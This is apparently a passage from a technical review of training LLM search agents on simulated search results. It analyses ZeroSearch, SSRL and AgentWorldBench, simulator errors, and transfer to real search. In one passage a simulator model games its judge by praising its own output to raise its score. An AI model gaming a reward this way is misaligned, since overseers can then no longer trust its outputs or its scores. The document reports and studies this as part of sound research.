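Web pages copy from one another, so five real results may all come from one press release. The agent's errors may also come from the web, so a common misconception can be in both its weights and the pages it retrieves. For beliefs like these, a real search engine behaves more like the simulator in the example than like the encyclopedia, and the difference between the two kinds of training is a matter of degree.

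Readers can sometimes detect copying from the details. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of three people who each say that John saw a bear at 10 p.m. on Tuesday. The details make it clear that all three are repeating one sighting, which wouldn't be obvious if each had said only that someone saw a bear. A web address or an author's name can help in the same way. The snippets that Sun and colleagues print are numbered extracts, mostly with no source attached, so an agent reading them has little information for detecting copying.

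Theory can't settle how dependent a simulator is, either. Pilditch and colleagues show this by adding a third friend, Danny, who has spoken to the first two and passes on only his own conclusion. The standard Bayesian method can't determine how much weight Danny deserves. Someone has to supply that number, which depends on whether his friends had separate forecasts and on how he combined what they told him. Similarly, a simulator was trained on an enormous number of pages, some independent and some copied, and writes a 30-word summary that shows none of this. The 80% in the worked example therefore has to be measured.

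### What the planted answer changes

The argument is different for beliefs about the final answer, because ZeroSearch puts the correct answer in the simulator's prompt. If the "useful" sets of results always contain that answer, as they do in the printed samples, then a useful set is right whenever it contradicts the agent's final answer. That makes it better evidence than the encyclopedia in the example, which was wrong 10% of the time.

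The reward therefore pushes the agent to follow documents. An agent that has never read a confident, relevant and wrong answer may trust real web pages too much, which is the opposite of the original worry that it would trust its own beliefs too much.

The "noisy" sets complicate this, because an agent that gets one must search again or rely on memory. At the end of the 7-billion-parameter agent's training, when three quarters of the sets are noisy, one search has a 25% chance of returning a useful set, and three searches have a 58% chance of returning at least one if the draws are independent. Searching again can earn reward, but so can answering from memory when the memory is correct. The noisy sets could therefore teach some self-reliance, though mainly when the documents are unhelpful rather than in conflict with the agent's memory.

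The planted answer doesn't prevent errors in intermediate facts, such as which singer launched Curious. When the agent and the simulator both wrongly believe it was Beyoncé, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it notices the mistake, so training neither reinforces nor corrects the false belief.

In the next search, the reward can do more harm by teaching the agent to give up a true belief because a document contradicts it. If the simulator writes that Beyoncé was born in McComb and the agent knows that she was born in Houston, the agent scores zero for answering "Houston" and gets full marks for following the false document and answering "McComb, Mississippi."

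SSRL has no planted answer, so the original argument applies to it more directly. In the extreme case, a model's own search results would support its belief equally often whether the belief was true or false. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the probability that the belief is true would stay at 0.70 whether the results agreed with it or contradicted it.

### Search habits and source weights

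All of this assumes that training changes how much weight an agent gives to documents, but it may mostly change other things, such as how well the agent searches. When Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA agent, the number of search rounds fell sharply early in training, while the reward rose only slowly. They think the model didn't yet know how to call the search engine and was making redundant calls. Later the number of rounds and the reward both rose steeply and then leveled off, which they attribute to the agent learning to find relevant documents.

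One of their transcripts shows such a skill. The question asks where the father of Clara Novello, an English singer, was born. The agent's first search returned five snippets that didn't give his birthplace, but one described a daughter of Vincent Novello. The agent inferred that Vincent was the father, searched for Vincent's birthplace and found London. Splitting a question into steps and rewording a failed query are useful whether or not the documents are true. An agent could learn these habits from a simulator full of errors and use them well on real pages.

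An agent would learn to change the weight it gives to documents only if it met documents that contradict its beliefs during training, responded to them differently across attempts at the same question, and got different rewards for those responses. Contradictions are rare in a closed loop, so such mixed groups of attempts are rarer too.

When an agent does learn how much to trust simulated results, that level of trust is likely to carry over to real search. Simulated results imitate the style of real ones, so it is hard for the agent to learn a different level of trust for each.

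### The four cases a test must separate

The argument predicts different faults for different designs. A closed loop may make agents too attached to their beliefs, while planted answers may make them too willing to follow documents. To tell these faults apart, a test needs to know whether the agent's belief was right before it searched and whether the document is right. That gives four cases:

| | Document right | Document wrong |
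|---|---|---|
| **Belief right** | The two agree, and almost any agent succeeds | The agent should keep its belief |
| **Belief wrong** | A surprising source, which the agent should follow | Neither has the answer, so the agent should keep searching |

In the worked example, 1,000 questions would divide as follows. The last three rows show how many answers each policy gets right. An ideal judge picks the right answer whenever either the belief or the document has it.

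| | Independent source | Simulator with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 630 |
| Belief right, document wrong | 70 | 70 |
| Belief wrong, document right | 270 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 240 |
| Score if the agent always keeps its belief | 700 | 700 |
| Score if it always follows the document | 900 | 690 |
| Score of an ideal judge | 970 | 760 |

Overall accuracy on real search can't show whether an agent weighs evidence. An agent that copies every document gets 900 out of 1,000 with the independent source, although it gives up a true belief whenever a document is wrong. When every document in a test contradicts the agent, copying gets a perfect score if the documents are all correct, and ignoring them gets one if they are all false. A test has to include both kinds of conflict, with a separate score for each.

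Before turning search on, the researchers also have to record each belief and the agent's confidence in it. Otherwise they can't tell whether an agent that ends up agreeing with a document changed its mind or agreed from the start. Because a planted answer affects only the final answer, a test of an agent trained with ZeroSearch should apply the four cases to intermediate facts, such as who launched the fragrance, as well as to the final answer, where she was born.

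## What simulated search results contain

Anyone can check a simulator's output against the public record. Sun and colleagues print four sets of results, twenty documents in all, from their 14-billion-parameter simulator, with a "useful" set and a "noisy" set for each of two questions. They chose these documents to illustrate the difference in quality, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show what kinds of mistakes a simulator makes when its prompt contains the answer to one question and it has to invent the rest.

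### The runner-up in the 2018 Tour de France

The first question asks who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, and the planted answer is Tom Dumoulin. Only one of the five useful snippets answers it, with a list of the riders from second place to fifth:

| Place | Simulated snippet | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Not listed | Geraint Thomas |
| 2nd | Tom Dumoulin | Tom Dumoulin |
| 3rd | Geraint Thomas | Chris Froome |
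| 4th | Jakob Fuglsang | Primož Roglič |
| 5th | Romain Bardet | Steven Kruijswijk |

The simulator gave all four riders the right country and team, but it put the race winner third, and the only correct placing was the one in its prompt.

The other four snippets also mix true and false details. One correctly calls the race the 105th edition, but adds that it was the first under a "new event president Étienne Thobois". Christian Prudhomme was still running the Tour, as he had for years. Another snippet correctly makes stage 20 a time trial but gives its length as 28.6 km, when it was 31 km. A third lists seven riders with unexplained numbers, including Simon Yates and Thibaut Pinot, who did not ride that year. The last describes a video of the final stage with 1.1 million views, a figure nobody can check because the simulator made up the page.

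An agent that reads this set and answers "Tom Dumoulin" gets the full reward. If it already knew that Thomas won, it has also read a document that contradicts a true belief. So simulated documents can contradict what the agent believes, at least on facts the question doesn't ask about. But here the document is wrong, and the agent gets the same reward whether or not it notices the error.

### The sequel to *The Alienist*

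The second question is which novel is the sequel to Caleb Carr's *The Alienist*, and the planted answer is *The Angel of Darkness*. Two of the five useful snippets identify it as the sequel, and one of those two correctly sets the story in New York in 1897. A third lists the title among other books without explaining how they are related.

The dates are less reliable. Carr published *The Angel of Darkness* in 1997, but one snippet calls it a 1994 novel and the list of books puts 2018 beside it. The 2018 could be the date of a reissue or of someone's reading list, but 1994 is wrong. It is the year *The Alienist* came out, as the simulator wrote in the noisy set for the same question. The snippet that gives 1994 also calls *The Alienist* Carr's debut, although he had published a novel in 1980.

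In these mistakes, the simulator seems to be imitating the general form of such a page and filling in a plausible year, rather than repeating a firm false belief. If it firmly believed that the sequel came out in 1994, it would be less likely to put 2018 beside the title two snippets earlier. The list of Tour riders could have the same explanation. The simulator had to put Dumoulin second, and the other names are all riders who might well have finished near the top.

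Whether simulated results agree on a false detail matters to the argument about closed loops, because an agent that reads the same false date in every result gets false confirmation. If it reads 1994 in one result and 2018 in another, it has a reason to doubt both and might learn to treat such details with caution.

### Noisy results don't argue back

The noisy snippets for the Tour question look like fragments of real pages about cycling. One is about prize money, and another is about how the organizers present awards after each stage. A third gives 1 minute 47 seconds as the biggest gap in the history of the race, although Vincenzo Nibali won by more than seven minutes in 2014. A fourth credits an unnamed Swiss rider with winning the Giro d'Italia and the Tour within two years of January 2017, which no Swiss rider did.

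The remaining snippet comes closest to containing a different answer. It lists Joop Zoetemelk as a second-placed rider, but for 1978. A careless agent might give his name as the answer, though the year is right beside it.

The noisy snippets for the Carr question are all about *The Alienist* or its television adaptation, and none mentions a sequel. One calls the alienist John Corrigan, but the character's name is Laszlo Kreizler.

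| Set of five documents | Answer the question correctly | Give a different answer | Contain a clearly false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour, useful | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| *The Alienist*, useful | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tour, noisy | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *The Alienist*, noisy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column leaves out doubtful cases, such as the list of book dates. By that count, the useful documents contain false statements as often as the noisy ones. This is unsurprising, because the simulator's training labels did not depend on whether a document was true.

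None of the twenty documents gives a confident wrong answer to the question, such as "2nd – Chris Froome", and neither version of the prompt calls for one. These samples fit the earlier point that adding noise makes results less helpful without making them contradict the agent more often.

### Queries that contain a wrong guess

A search engine can only return text that already exists, so the agent that searched for Sam Peckinpah got a real passage about him and had to connect him to the film on its own. A simulator given the same query could add a sentence crediting him with the film.

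The ZeroSearch prompt does little to stop the simulator from accepting a query's mistaken premise. It gives the simulator no way to return nothing or to point out the mistake, and the answer included in the prompt doesn't help with intermediate facts. If the agent searches for "Beyoncé Curious fragrance launch", the easiest useful document to write is one that accepts the false premise that the fragrance is Beyoncé's.

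The broadest fidelity test described below doesn't measure how often simulators accept a false premise. For other kinds of tool, it includes cases where the right output is an error, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. It omits such cases for search because most of the recorded searches succeeded.

### Grading simulators against real results

That test is AgentWorldBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026. It measures how closely a language model can imitate seven kinds of environment, including a search engine, a command line and a web browser. The team ran strong agents on existing benchmarks and recorded what each real tool returned. The model under test receives the history of a recorded session and the agent's next action, and must predict the tool's output. The benchmark has 2,170 such predictions, about 460 of them for search.

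A second language model, GPT-5.2, then compares each prediction with the real output. It scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism and quality, where quality means being complete without being wordy. The final score is the average of these five, rescaled to 0 to 100.

Search was the hardest of the seven environments for all sixteen models:

| Environment | Best score | Model |
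|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 70.10 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software engineering | 68.49 | Qwen-AgentWorld, larger version |
| Command line | 59.18 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web browser | 54.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Search | 37.82 | Qwen-AgentWorld, larger version |

If the rescaling turns a mark of 1 into 0 and a mark of 5 into 100, the best search score is an average of about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for tool calls. Most models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rescaled search score of 29.30, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model not trained as a simulator had 18.78. ZeroSearch's simulator is smaller and from an earlier generation, so it would probably not do well either, although its fine-tuning on real snippets should help with format.

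The Qwen team blames the low search scores on the changing content of the web and the difficulty of keeping facts consistent over long chains of searches. Another, more basic reason is that a model can work out what a command will print from the command itself and the files it has already seen, but it must already know who came third in a bicycle race.

However, part of the gap comes from the scoring rules. A model imitating a command line has no information about which files were already on the machine, so the judge accepts any plausible guess. For search, the judge requires an exact match for facts and sources that appear in the real results. A simulator that returned five accurate, relevant pages would still lose points if the real engine had returned five others. That kind of mismatch hardly matters for training an agent, so 37.82 probably understates how usable the best simulated results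 are.

The score can also rise without the simulator learning any new facts about the world. In one experiment, the Qwen team trained a model with reinforcement learning on command-line sessions only, and its search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0. Command-line output contains very little about film directors or perfumes. The model may have become better at using facts it already had, or it may have improved on format and realism, but the score is a single average that doesn't separate the two.

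All three judges the team tried scored format and consistency highest and factuality lowest, although this ranking covers all seven environments together. When the team trained its smaller simulator with these scores as the main reward, the average factuality score rose only from 2.03 to 2.26 and remained the lowest of the five qualities.

People often judge a source by whether its statements fit together, and an agent might learn to do the same. This test is unreliable for a simulator that is more consistent than it is accurate, because its statements could fit together well and still be wrong.

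The test probably makes simulators look better than they are in one respect. Each prediction starts from a real history, so a simulator never has to build on its own earlier mistakes. In training it does, at least indirectly, because the agent's next query depends on what the simulator wrote last time.

### Realistic-looking sources

Training can make simulated results look more like real ones in small ways. For a query about the 2014 film *Big Eyes*, the Qwen team's simulator produced an IMDb web address with a plausible but invented identifier after 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it listed results in a natural order, with Wikipedia first, then IMDb, the *New York Times* and Rotten Tomatoes, and the snippets were more specific.

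When a simulator attributes its results to four well-known publications, they look independent even though the same model wrote them all. Most of ZeroSearch's snippets are unsourced, which makes them less realistic but also less misleading.

The same paper argues that directly imitating a real search engine risks introducing "fabricated but plausible-looking facts that the agent later treats as true". This risk is part of the Qwen team's case for training search agents in fictional worlds, a method that a later section examines.

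### Who checks the simulator

A language model that grades simulated results without access to the real ones can only catch mistakes it doesn't share. If the judge also associates Curious with Beyoncé, it will pass a snippet that makes the same association. AgentWorldBench avoids much of this circularity by giving the judge the real tool's output.

This also makes different judges agree on how the models rank. The Qwen team had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each score every model separately, and the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. The scores differed, with Gemini the most generous and GPT-5.2 the strictest. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single score, and the 37.82 came from a strict judge.

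A judge that sees the real output can still reward the wrong thing. During training, the team's simulator began adding praise for its own output, such as a note that an operation had finished with every field filled in correctly, because this raised its score. In response, the team based a tenth of the reward on fixed programs that check for specific content, and separated the predicted output from the simulator's reasoning before scoring it.

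Those fixed checks also serve as a second test, which measures something different from fidelity. For search, they check whether a simulator follows instructions, such as an order to withhold some information, and whether it remembers earlier turns. Training a model as a simulator improved one and worsened the other:

| Larger Qwen model, search only | Before simulator training | After |
|---|---|---|
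| Similarity to real results (0 to 100) | 30.81 | 37.82 |
| Passed the fixed checks | 63.50% | 58.95% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored low on fidelity but passed 77.55% of the fixed checks on search, the most of any model in that test. Control over the results was the better of the two arguments for using a simulator, and these figures suggest that trainers can get a good deal of it from a model that is poor at reproducing what a search engine would return.

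### Slips, settled errors and blank spots

None of this shows whether a simulator's mistakes are random or are errors it makes nearly every time. The best available evidence is the sampling test mentioned earlier. Fan and colleagues ran it on three model families, with models ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per question.

They scored the samples in two ways. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If K is the total number of samples and C of them are correct, the score for one question is

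pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k samples from the K − C wrong ones) / (ways to choose k samples from all K)

If 64 of 1,024 answers are correct, a randomly chosen answer is right about 6% of the time, but a random group of 16 contains at least one right answer about 65% of the time.

By this measure, the models seem to contain a lot of knowledge. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require two facts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 87.2% with 1,024 samples, up from roughly 35% with one. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it reached 81.2% given enough tries, almost matching the 81.4% reached by a version of Llama with nearly nine times as many parameters.

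Pass@k is a generous measure, though. An answer that a model gives once in a thousand tries has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 samples. Some questions, such as which of two people is older, have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random will soon get them right. A high score therefore shows only that the model can produce the right answer, which it may not believe.

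The second measure, maj@k, counts a question as solved only if the most common answer is right. Taking more samples barely raised this score. Voting would remove random slips, so they can't be the main source of error. The model may keep giving the same wrong answers, as Fan and colleagues suggest, or it may have no real belief about the question and scatter its guesses.

Three invented questions show the difference:

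| | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | At least one right in 1,024 | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 40% | 5% | Almost certain | Right |
| Settled error | 10% | 60% | Almost certain | The same wrong answer each time |
| Blank spot | 1% | 2% | Almost certain | Usually wrong, and different each time |

Pass@k is nearly perfect in every row. Only the vote distinguishes the first row from the others, and neither measure distinguishes the second from the third. To do that, the researchers would have to report the share of samples that give the most common wrong answer.

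A settled error would give a search agent false confirmation. With a blank spot, the simulator names Beyoncé in one search and someone else in the next, so the agent sees contradictions, but they are uninformative. The dates for the Carr novel look more like a blank spot. The closed-loop argument depends on settled errors, and the sampling results are consistent with many such errors but don't show how many there are.

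### Errors that two models share

Repeated sampling only compares a model with itself. This is enough for SSRL, where the agent writes its own search results. In ZeroSearch, a separate model writes them, so the argument that they reinforce the agent's false beliefs depends on both models sharing those beliefs.

Accuracy scores give a rough lower limit on how often two models are both wrong. Sun and colleagues report scores for untrained models that were told to reason first and answered without searching. On Natural Questions, one of the question sets they also train on, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model got 12.8% right and the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 model got 26.2%. Together, the models answered at most 39% of the questions correctly, so both were wrong on at least 61%. The scoring accepts only exact matches, so some of these answers were probably right but worded differently.

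Two models can both get a question wrong without giving the same wrong answer. If the agent would answer "Beyoncé" and the simulator "Christina Aguilera", the simulated results will contradict the agent and give it some reason to doubt both names. Accuracy scores don't show how often the two models' wrong answers match across that 61%, which could be nearly always or almost never.

Fan and colleagues found that Llama models were better than Qwen models at answering from memory, although earlier work had found Qwen models stronger at mathematics. This suggests that model families may differ in what they know, so a Llama agent paired with a Qwen simulator may meet more disagreement than a Qwen agent would. But one family could also score higher on average by knowing everything the other does and a little more, in which case the weaker family's simulator would offer few useful corrections.

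Researchers could fairly easily measure how often the simulator shares the agent's false beliefs. They could ask both models the same questions many times with no search engine, find each model's most common wrong answer, and count how often the two match. They could then compare the match rate with the earlier worked example, in which keeping a contradicted belief benefited the agent only if the simulator supported more than about 77% of the agent's false beliefs. The simulator would have to answer through its usual prompt, with the planted answer included, because the prompt changes what it writes.

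## Agents trained on simulated results and tested on real search

If training on simulated results damaged the way agents handle evidence, the damage should show when they switch to a real search engine. ZeroSearch's published results on this switch, called sim-to-real transfer, are good, and they are the strongest evidence against such damage.

### ZeroSearch agents with Google

Sun and colleagues trained six starting models twice each, once on their simulator and once on Google. At test time, every agent used Google, with five results per search. The test covered seven sets of questions, only two of which had supplied training questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over all seven sets and separately for PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and works. Unlike "base" models, "instruct" models have had extra training in following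 instructions.

| Starting model | Average, simulator | Average, Google | PopQA, simulator | PopQA, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, base | 40.93 | 39.51 | 60.40 | 54.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, instruct | 39.08 | 38.17 | 48.80 | 51.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, base | 34.47 | 32.81 | 41.40 | 44.20 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, instruct | 31.70 | 28.13 | 44.80 | 26.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, base | 36.07 | 34.21 | 48.40 | 44.00 |
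| LLaMA-3.2 3B, instruct | 30.98 | 30.48 | 46.00 | 44.20 |

The simulator-trained agent has the higher average in all six rows, but most of the gaps are small. On six of the seven sets the scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 questions per set. With that many questions, chance could easily move the gap between two averages by a point or more. The only large gap is for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model, and three quarters of it comes from PopQA, where the Google-trained agent scored 26.00 and every other agent in the table scored above 41. That training run may have gone badly. Still, since the simulator-trained agent scored higher in all six rows, simulated training is unlikely to be much worse than training on Google.

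The comparison agents' training data is not certain. Fan and colleagues list identical scores for the LLaMA-3.2 agents but describe them as trained on Wikipedia. If that is right, those agents first saw Google's snippets in the test, while the ZeroSearch agents had trained on imitations of them.

Fan and colleagues also report ZeroSearch results for a larger model, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and these are mixed. The instruct version averaged 41.5 after simulated training and 37.1 after training on real documents. The base version did worse after simulated training, averaging 27.9 compared with 40.4 after training on real documents.

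### What PopQA can and can't test

PopQA is a useful test because a model has little stored knowledge of the answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 3.8% of the questions right when Sun and colleagues told it to reason and answer without searching. Reinforcement learning without a search engine raised the base version to 27.4%. The ZeroSearch agent built from the same base model scored 60.4% with Google, so it must have taken a large share of its answers from the pages it read and can't have learned to ignore them.

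The comparison with Google-trained agents is less clear. The ZeroSearch agents scored higher on PopQA for four models and lower for two. Chance could explain a gap of about three points on 500 questions, so both deficits (2.8 points each) and one of the leads are too small to interpret.

PopQA also mostly tests the easier case. When a question is about an obscure novelist, the agent probably has no firm belief about the answer, so it can easily accept what the page says. The harder case is when the agent is confident in a wrong answer and the page contradicts it. Some PopQA questions will be like this, but the score doesn't separate them from the rest.

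### How much the simulator's facts matter

Sun and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on simulators of different sizes, with and without the fine-tuning on real search results. Before any training, this model averaged 8.82 when searching with Google.

| Simulator | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.44 | 30.47 |
| 7 billion parameters | 31.39 | 33.53 |
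| 14 billion parameters | 31.50 | 34.47 |
| Google, for comparison | 32.81 | 32.81 |

Even the worst simulator, a small model not trained to imitate a search engine, gave the agent about 86% of the improvement that Google gave it. Most of what the agent learned must therefore not depend on accurate documents, such as the required format, when to issue a query and how to pull a short answer out of a snippet. This is encouraging for simulated training, but it also makes average accuracy a poor way to detect harm, because a change in how the agent weighs evidence would have to show up in the few remaining points of accuracy.

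ZeroSearch comes closest to a closed loop with its fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter simulator, which is the same size as the agent and belongs to the same model family. The agent trained with this simulator scored 2.3 points lower than the one trained on Google. A closed loop could explain the loss, but a simpler explanation is that small models make poor search engines. Sun and colleagues favor the simpler explanation, and say that larger simulators imitate search better and separate useful results from noisy ones more clearly. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing simulators that are equally accurate but share different numbers of errors with the agent.

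The large simulator's lead over Google seems to come mostly from being able to control noise. When the team kept the share of noisy results at 50% throughout training, instead of raising it gradually, the Qwen agent averaged 32.59, slightly below the Google-trained agent. The LLaMA agent averaged 34.84, still a little above the Google-trained one. Under the gradual schedule, the Qwen agent saw only about 10% noise on average, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of raising noise gradually from the effect of having less of it.

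The choice of training algorithm matters about as much as the choice of search engine. The 34.47 in the table comes from training with the REINFORCE algorithm. The same setup gave 33.17 with GRPO and 32.67 with PPO.

### An agent that seldom searches twice

*Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports a lower average for a 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch agent on the same seven sets, 31.8 compared with the 39.08 that Sun and colleagues reported for their instruct version. The two setups differ at least in the number of results per search (three instead of five), so the gap is weak evidence about the agent itself.

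This agent issued an average of only 1.12 queries per question, although it could have searched three times and four of the seven sets consist of questions that combine two or more facts.

One possible cause is that the simulator's prompt contains the planted answer from the first query on. A search for the fragrance Curious could therefore return a snippet that mentions McComb, and the agent could earn its reward without a second search. On Google, the first page would usually give only the singer's name. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though, and Sun and colleagues' published transcripts show agents searching twice. If it is right, simulated training could reduce an agent's exposure to contrary evidence without changing how it treats any single document, because an agent that stops after one search rarely reaches a page that contradicts its beliefs.

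### Giving real search to an agent that only read itself

SSRL is the harder case for transfer to real search, because its agents write all their own search results in training. Fan and colleagues tested these agents on six sets of questions, leaving out PopQA, and then replaced some of the self-written results with real ones. The swap was easy because the agents use the same format as Search-R1. The table shows the average score by which results came from real search.

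| Model (all instruct) | None | Last one only | First one only | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 35.2 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 26.0 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 30.2 | 28.2 | 36.5 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Three of the four models improved a good deal with real search. The larger Qwen model went from 30.2 to 47.9, about ten points above the ZeroSearch agents of the same size that Fan and colleagues list. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen model had read only documents it had written itself, yet it made good use of Google's results. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that training an agent on its own text teaches it to disregard outside evidence.

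The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got worse with real search results. Fan and colleagues suggest that it struggles to use external information because real results differ from the ones it writes for itself. The drop was largest on the question sets where it did well from memory. On Natural Questions its score fell from 48.0 to 33.2, so it answered at least 14.8% of the questions correctly from memory and then got them wrong with real results. An agent that trusted its own beliefs too much would have kept those answers. Either the model gave up true beliefs because of something it read, or the unfamiliar text disrupted its reasoning.

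This result is difficult to interpret. The Llama model did better when all its searches returned real results (40.2) than when at most three did (35.5). It made 2.6 searches per question on average, so the two settings should differ only on the minority of questions where it searched more than three times. Those questions probably don't explain a gap of almost five points, so something else may be affecting the scores, perhaps the way the software inserted the results.

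### Why the first result matters most

The "last one only" column may be the most relevant to whether agents learn to trust what they already believe. For all four models, making only the final result real gave a slightly lower score than using no real results. Making only the first result real raised the scores of three of the four by 4.8 to 6.3 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that the first result anchors the rest of the attempt.

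An agent that weighs evidence well should be able to use a correct document whenever it arrives. If a real page that comes last makes no difference, the agent may have already settled on an answer and be looking only for agreement with it. That would be close to the third claim, that agents learn to treat agreement with their beliefs as evidence.

But the agent's queries could produce the same pattern. By its last search, an SSRL agent is usually checking something it has already written. In the Ben-Eliezer transcript, it looked up a birth year that it had just invented. If the first self-written result names the wrong person, the last query will be about that person too, and an accurate page about the wrong person can't correct the mistake. The agent that searched for Sam Peckinpah failed this way even though all its documents were real. To separate the two explanations, researchers could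 insert a page that plainly contradicts the agent's working answer, whatever the agent searched for, and see whether it changes its answer. They would also need to run the test on an agent trained on real results, since that agent may have the same weakness.

### Searching only when uncertain

Since SSRL agents can answer many questions from memory, Fan and colleagues tried letting them use the search engine only when they seemed unsure. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts almost all its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over several:

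H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible next words, and p is the probability of each. Their method, entropy-guided search, always sends the first query to the real search engine. After that, if entropy rises as the model writes a query, the software treats the model as uncertain and sends that query to the search engine too. Otherwise, the model writes the results itself.

This cut the number of searches by 20% to 42%. Accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell for the other two. The larger Qwen model lost the most, falling from 46.8 to 43.4.

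The weakness is that entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on whether the likely word is true. If a model gives "Beyoncé" a probability of 0.97 and "Britney" 0.03, the entropy is about 0.19 bits. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same entropy. A model split 40/35/25 between three singers has an entropy of 1.56 bits, so its query would be sent out. The rule therefore sends out queries where the model is unsure and keeps back those where it is confident, whether it is right or wrong.

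Suppose an agent's first search correctly returns Britney Spears as the singer of "Curious". Spears was born in McComb but grew up in Kentwood, Louisiana, and a model could easily be sure that she was born in Kentwood. Its query for her birthplace would then show little uncertainty, so the model would write a snippet naming Kentwood and never see the page that gives McComb. A surprising source is useful for correcting this kind of error. Checking uncertainty in the query makes the problem worse, because the model can be sure how to word a question even when it has the wrong answer.

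The results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fit this account. On a sample of 200 questions, the four SSRL models scored between 2.7% and 7.0% from memory and between 35.0% and 51.0% with real search throughout. With entropy-guided search, their scores were 2.5 to 6 points lower than with real search throughout. Each gap is at most 12 questions, but all four models did worse, and on questions this hard they were presumably confident about some things they didn't know.

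*More-Efficient Agentic Search*, a summary of SSRL for a general technical audience, suggests a hybrid approach in which an agent consults its own knowledge first and searches the web only when it detects a gap. This is a sensible way to save money, but the agent can't detect a gap where it already holds a false belief.

### Training by vote, then adding real search

SSRL with TTRL is the most closed design and has the highest scores. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35.2 when trained with an answer key and 56.1 when trained with a majority vote, but only the vote-trained model had practiced on the test questions.

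What happened when these models got real search is more informative:

| Model (3 billion parameters) | Trained with | Own results only | Real search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | Answer key | 35.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | Majority vote | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Answer key | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Majority vote | 43.5 | 42.9 |

Google raised the scores of the models trained with an answer key by about seven points. The models trained by vote didn't improve, even though they still got about half of the questions wrong and should have had plenty of room to do so.

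Fan and colleagues conclude that the vote-trained models rely too heavily on their internal knowledge and don't adapt easily to real search. The models answered nearly every question after a single query. They also tended to name a candidate and then check it, instead of working through the clues in order.

Of all the results for simulator-trained agents, this comes closest to what the closed-loop argument predicts, but memorization could also explain it. After 80 passes over the same questions, a model may have memorized an answer to each one and so have little use for a search engine, whether or not it had learned anything general about evidence. Testing the vote-trained models on questions they hadn't practiced on would help distinguish the two explanations.

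The same pattern appeared on BrowseComp, a set of very difficult questions that give vague clues about an obscure target. Real search lowered the Llama model's score from 6.2 to 4.1 and the Qwen model's from 3.9 to 1.4.

The transcripts that Fan and colleagues print for one of these questions show that a model can reach a correct answer from false information. The question describes a footballer who moved clubs in exchange for another player, and asks how many league goals he had scored for the club he left. The answer is 76. Without real search, the Llama model wrote a search result in which the player was Daniel Sturridge, who had moved from Manchester City to Liverpool in 2013 and had scored 76 league goals for City. Sturridge actually joined Liverpool from Chelsea, and he scored only a handful of league goals for City. The model answered "76" and was marked correct.

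With real search, the model issued a similar query and got snippets about Cristiano Ronaldo's transfer to Real Madrid and a list of American college football transfers. Neither fits the question. The model wrote that it had found the player, without naming anyone, and answered "105". It seems to have followed the steps of checking while the documents had almost no effect on its answer. This is a single case that the researchers chose to print, so we can't tell from it how often the models do this.

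### Old questions with old answers

All these averages depend on the test questions, which are mostly several years old and largely drawn from Wikipedia. TriviaQA dates from 2017, HotpotQA from 2018 and Natural Questions from 2019. Language models have probably read much of the source text, and often the questions too. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions exactly right without searching, and takes this as a sign that the benchmarks overlap with the model's training text. The 8-billion-parameter SSRL Llama model scored 43.1 from memory, higher than the ZeroSearch and Search-R1 agents built on the same model scored when using Google.

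Questions about current events don't necessarily avoid this problem. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro without internet access on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. It got 74.3% right, compared with 20.5% on questions about recent news.

An agent can also be penalized for finding current information when the answer key is outdated. Zhang and colleagues found examples in the questions that ZeroSearch and Search-R1 both train on. One answer key lists 13 conference championships for the University of Georgia, although the newer figure is 16. Another lists India's economy as the seventh largest in the world, although it has since become the fourth. An agent that trains on Google may find the current figure, report it and score zero. In ZeroSearch, the simulator's prompt includes the outdated figure, so the simulated documents will tend to repeat it. This spares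 the agent a misleading penalty, but it also keeps the agent from seeing pages with newer information than it remembers.

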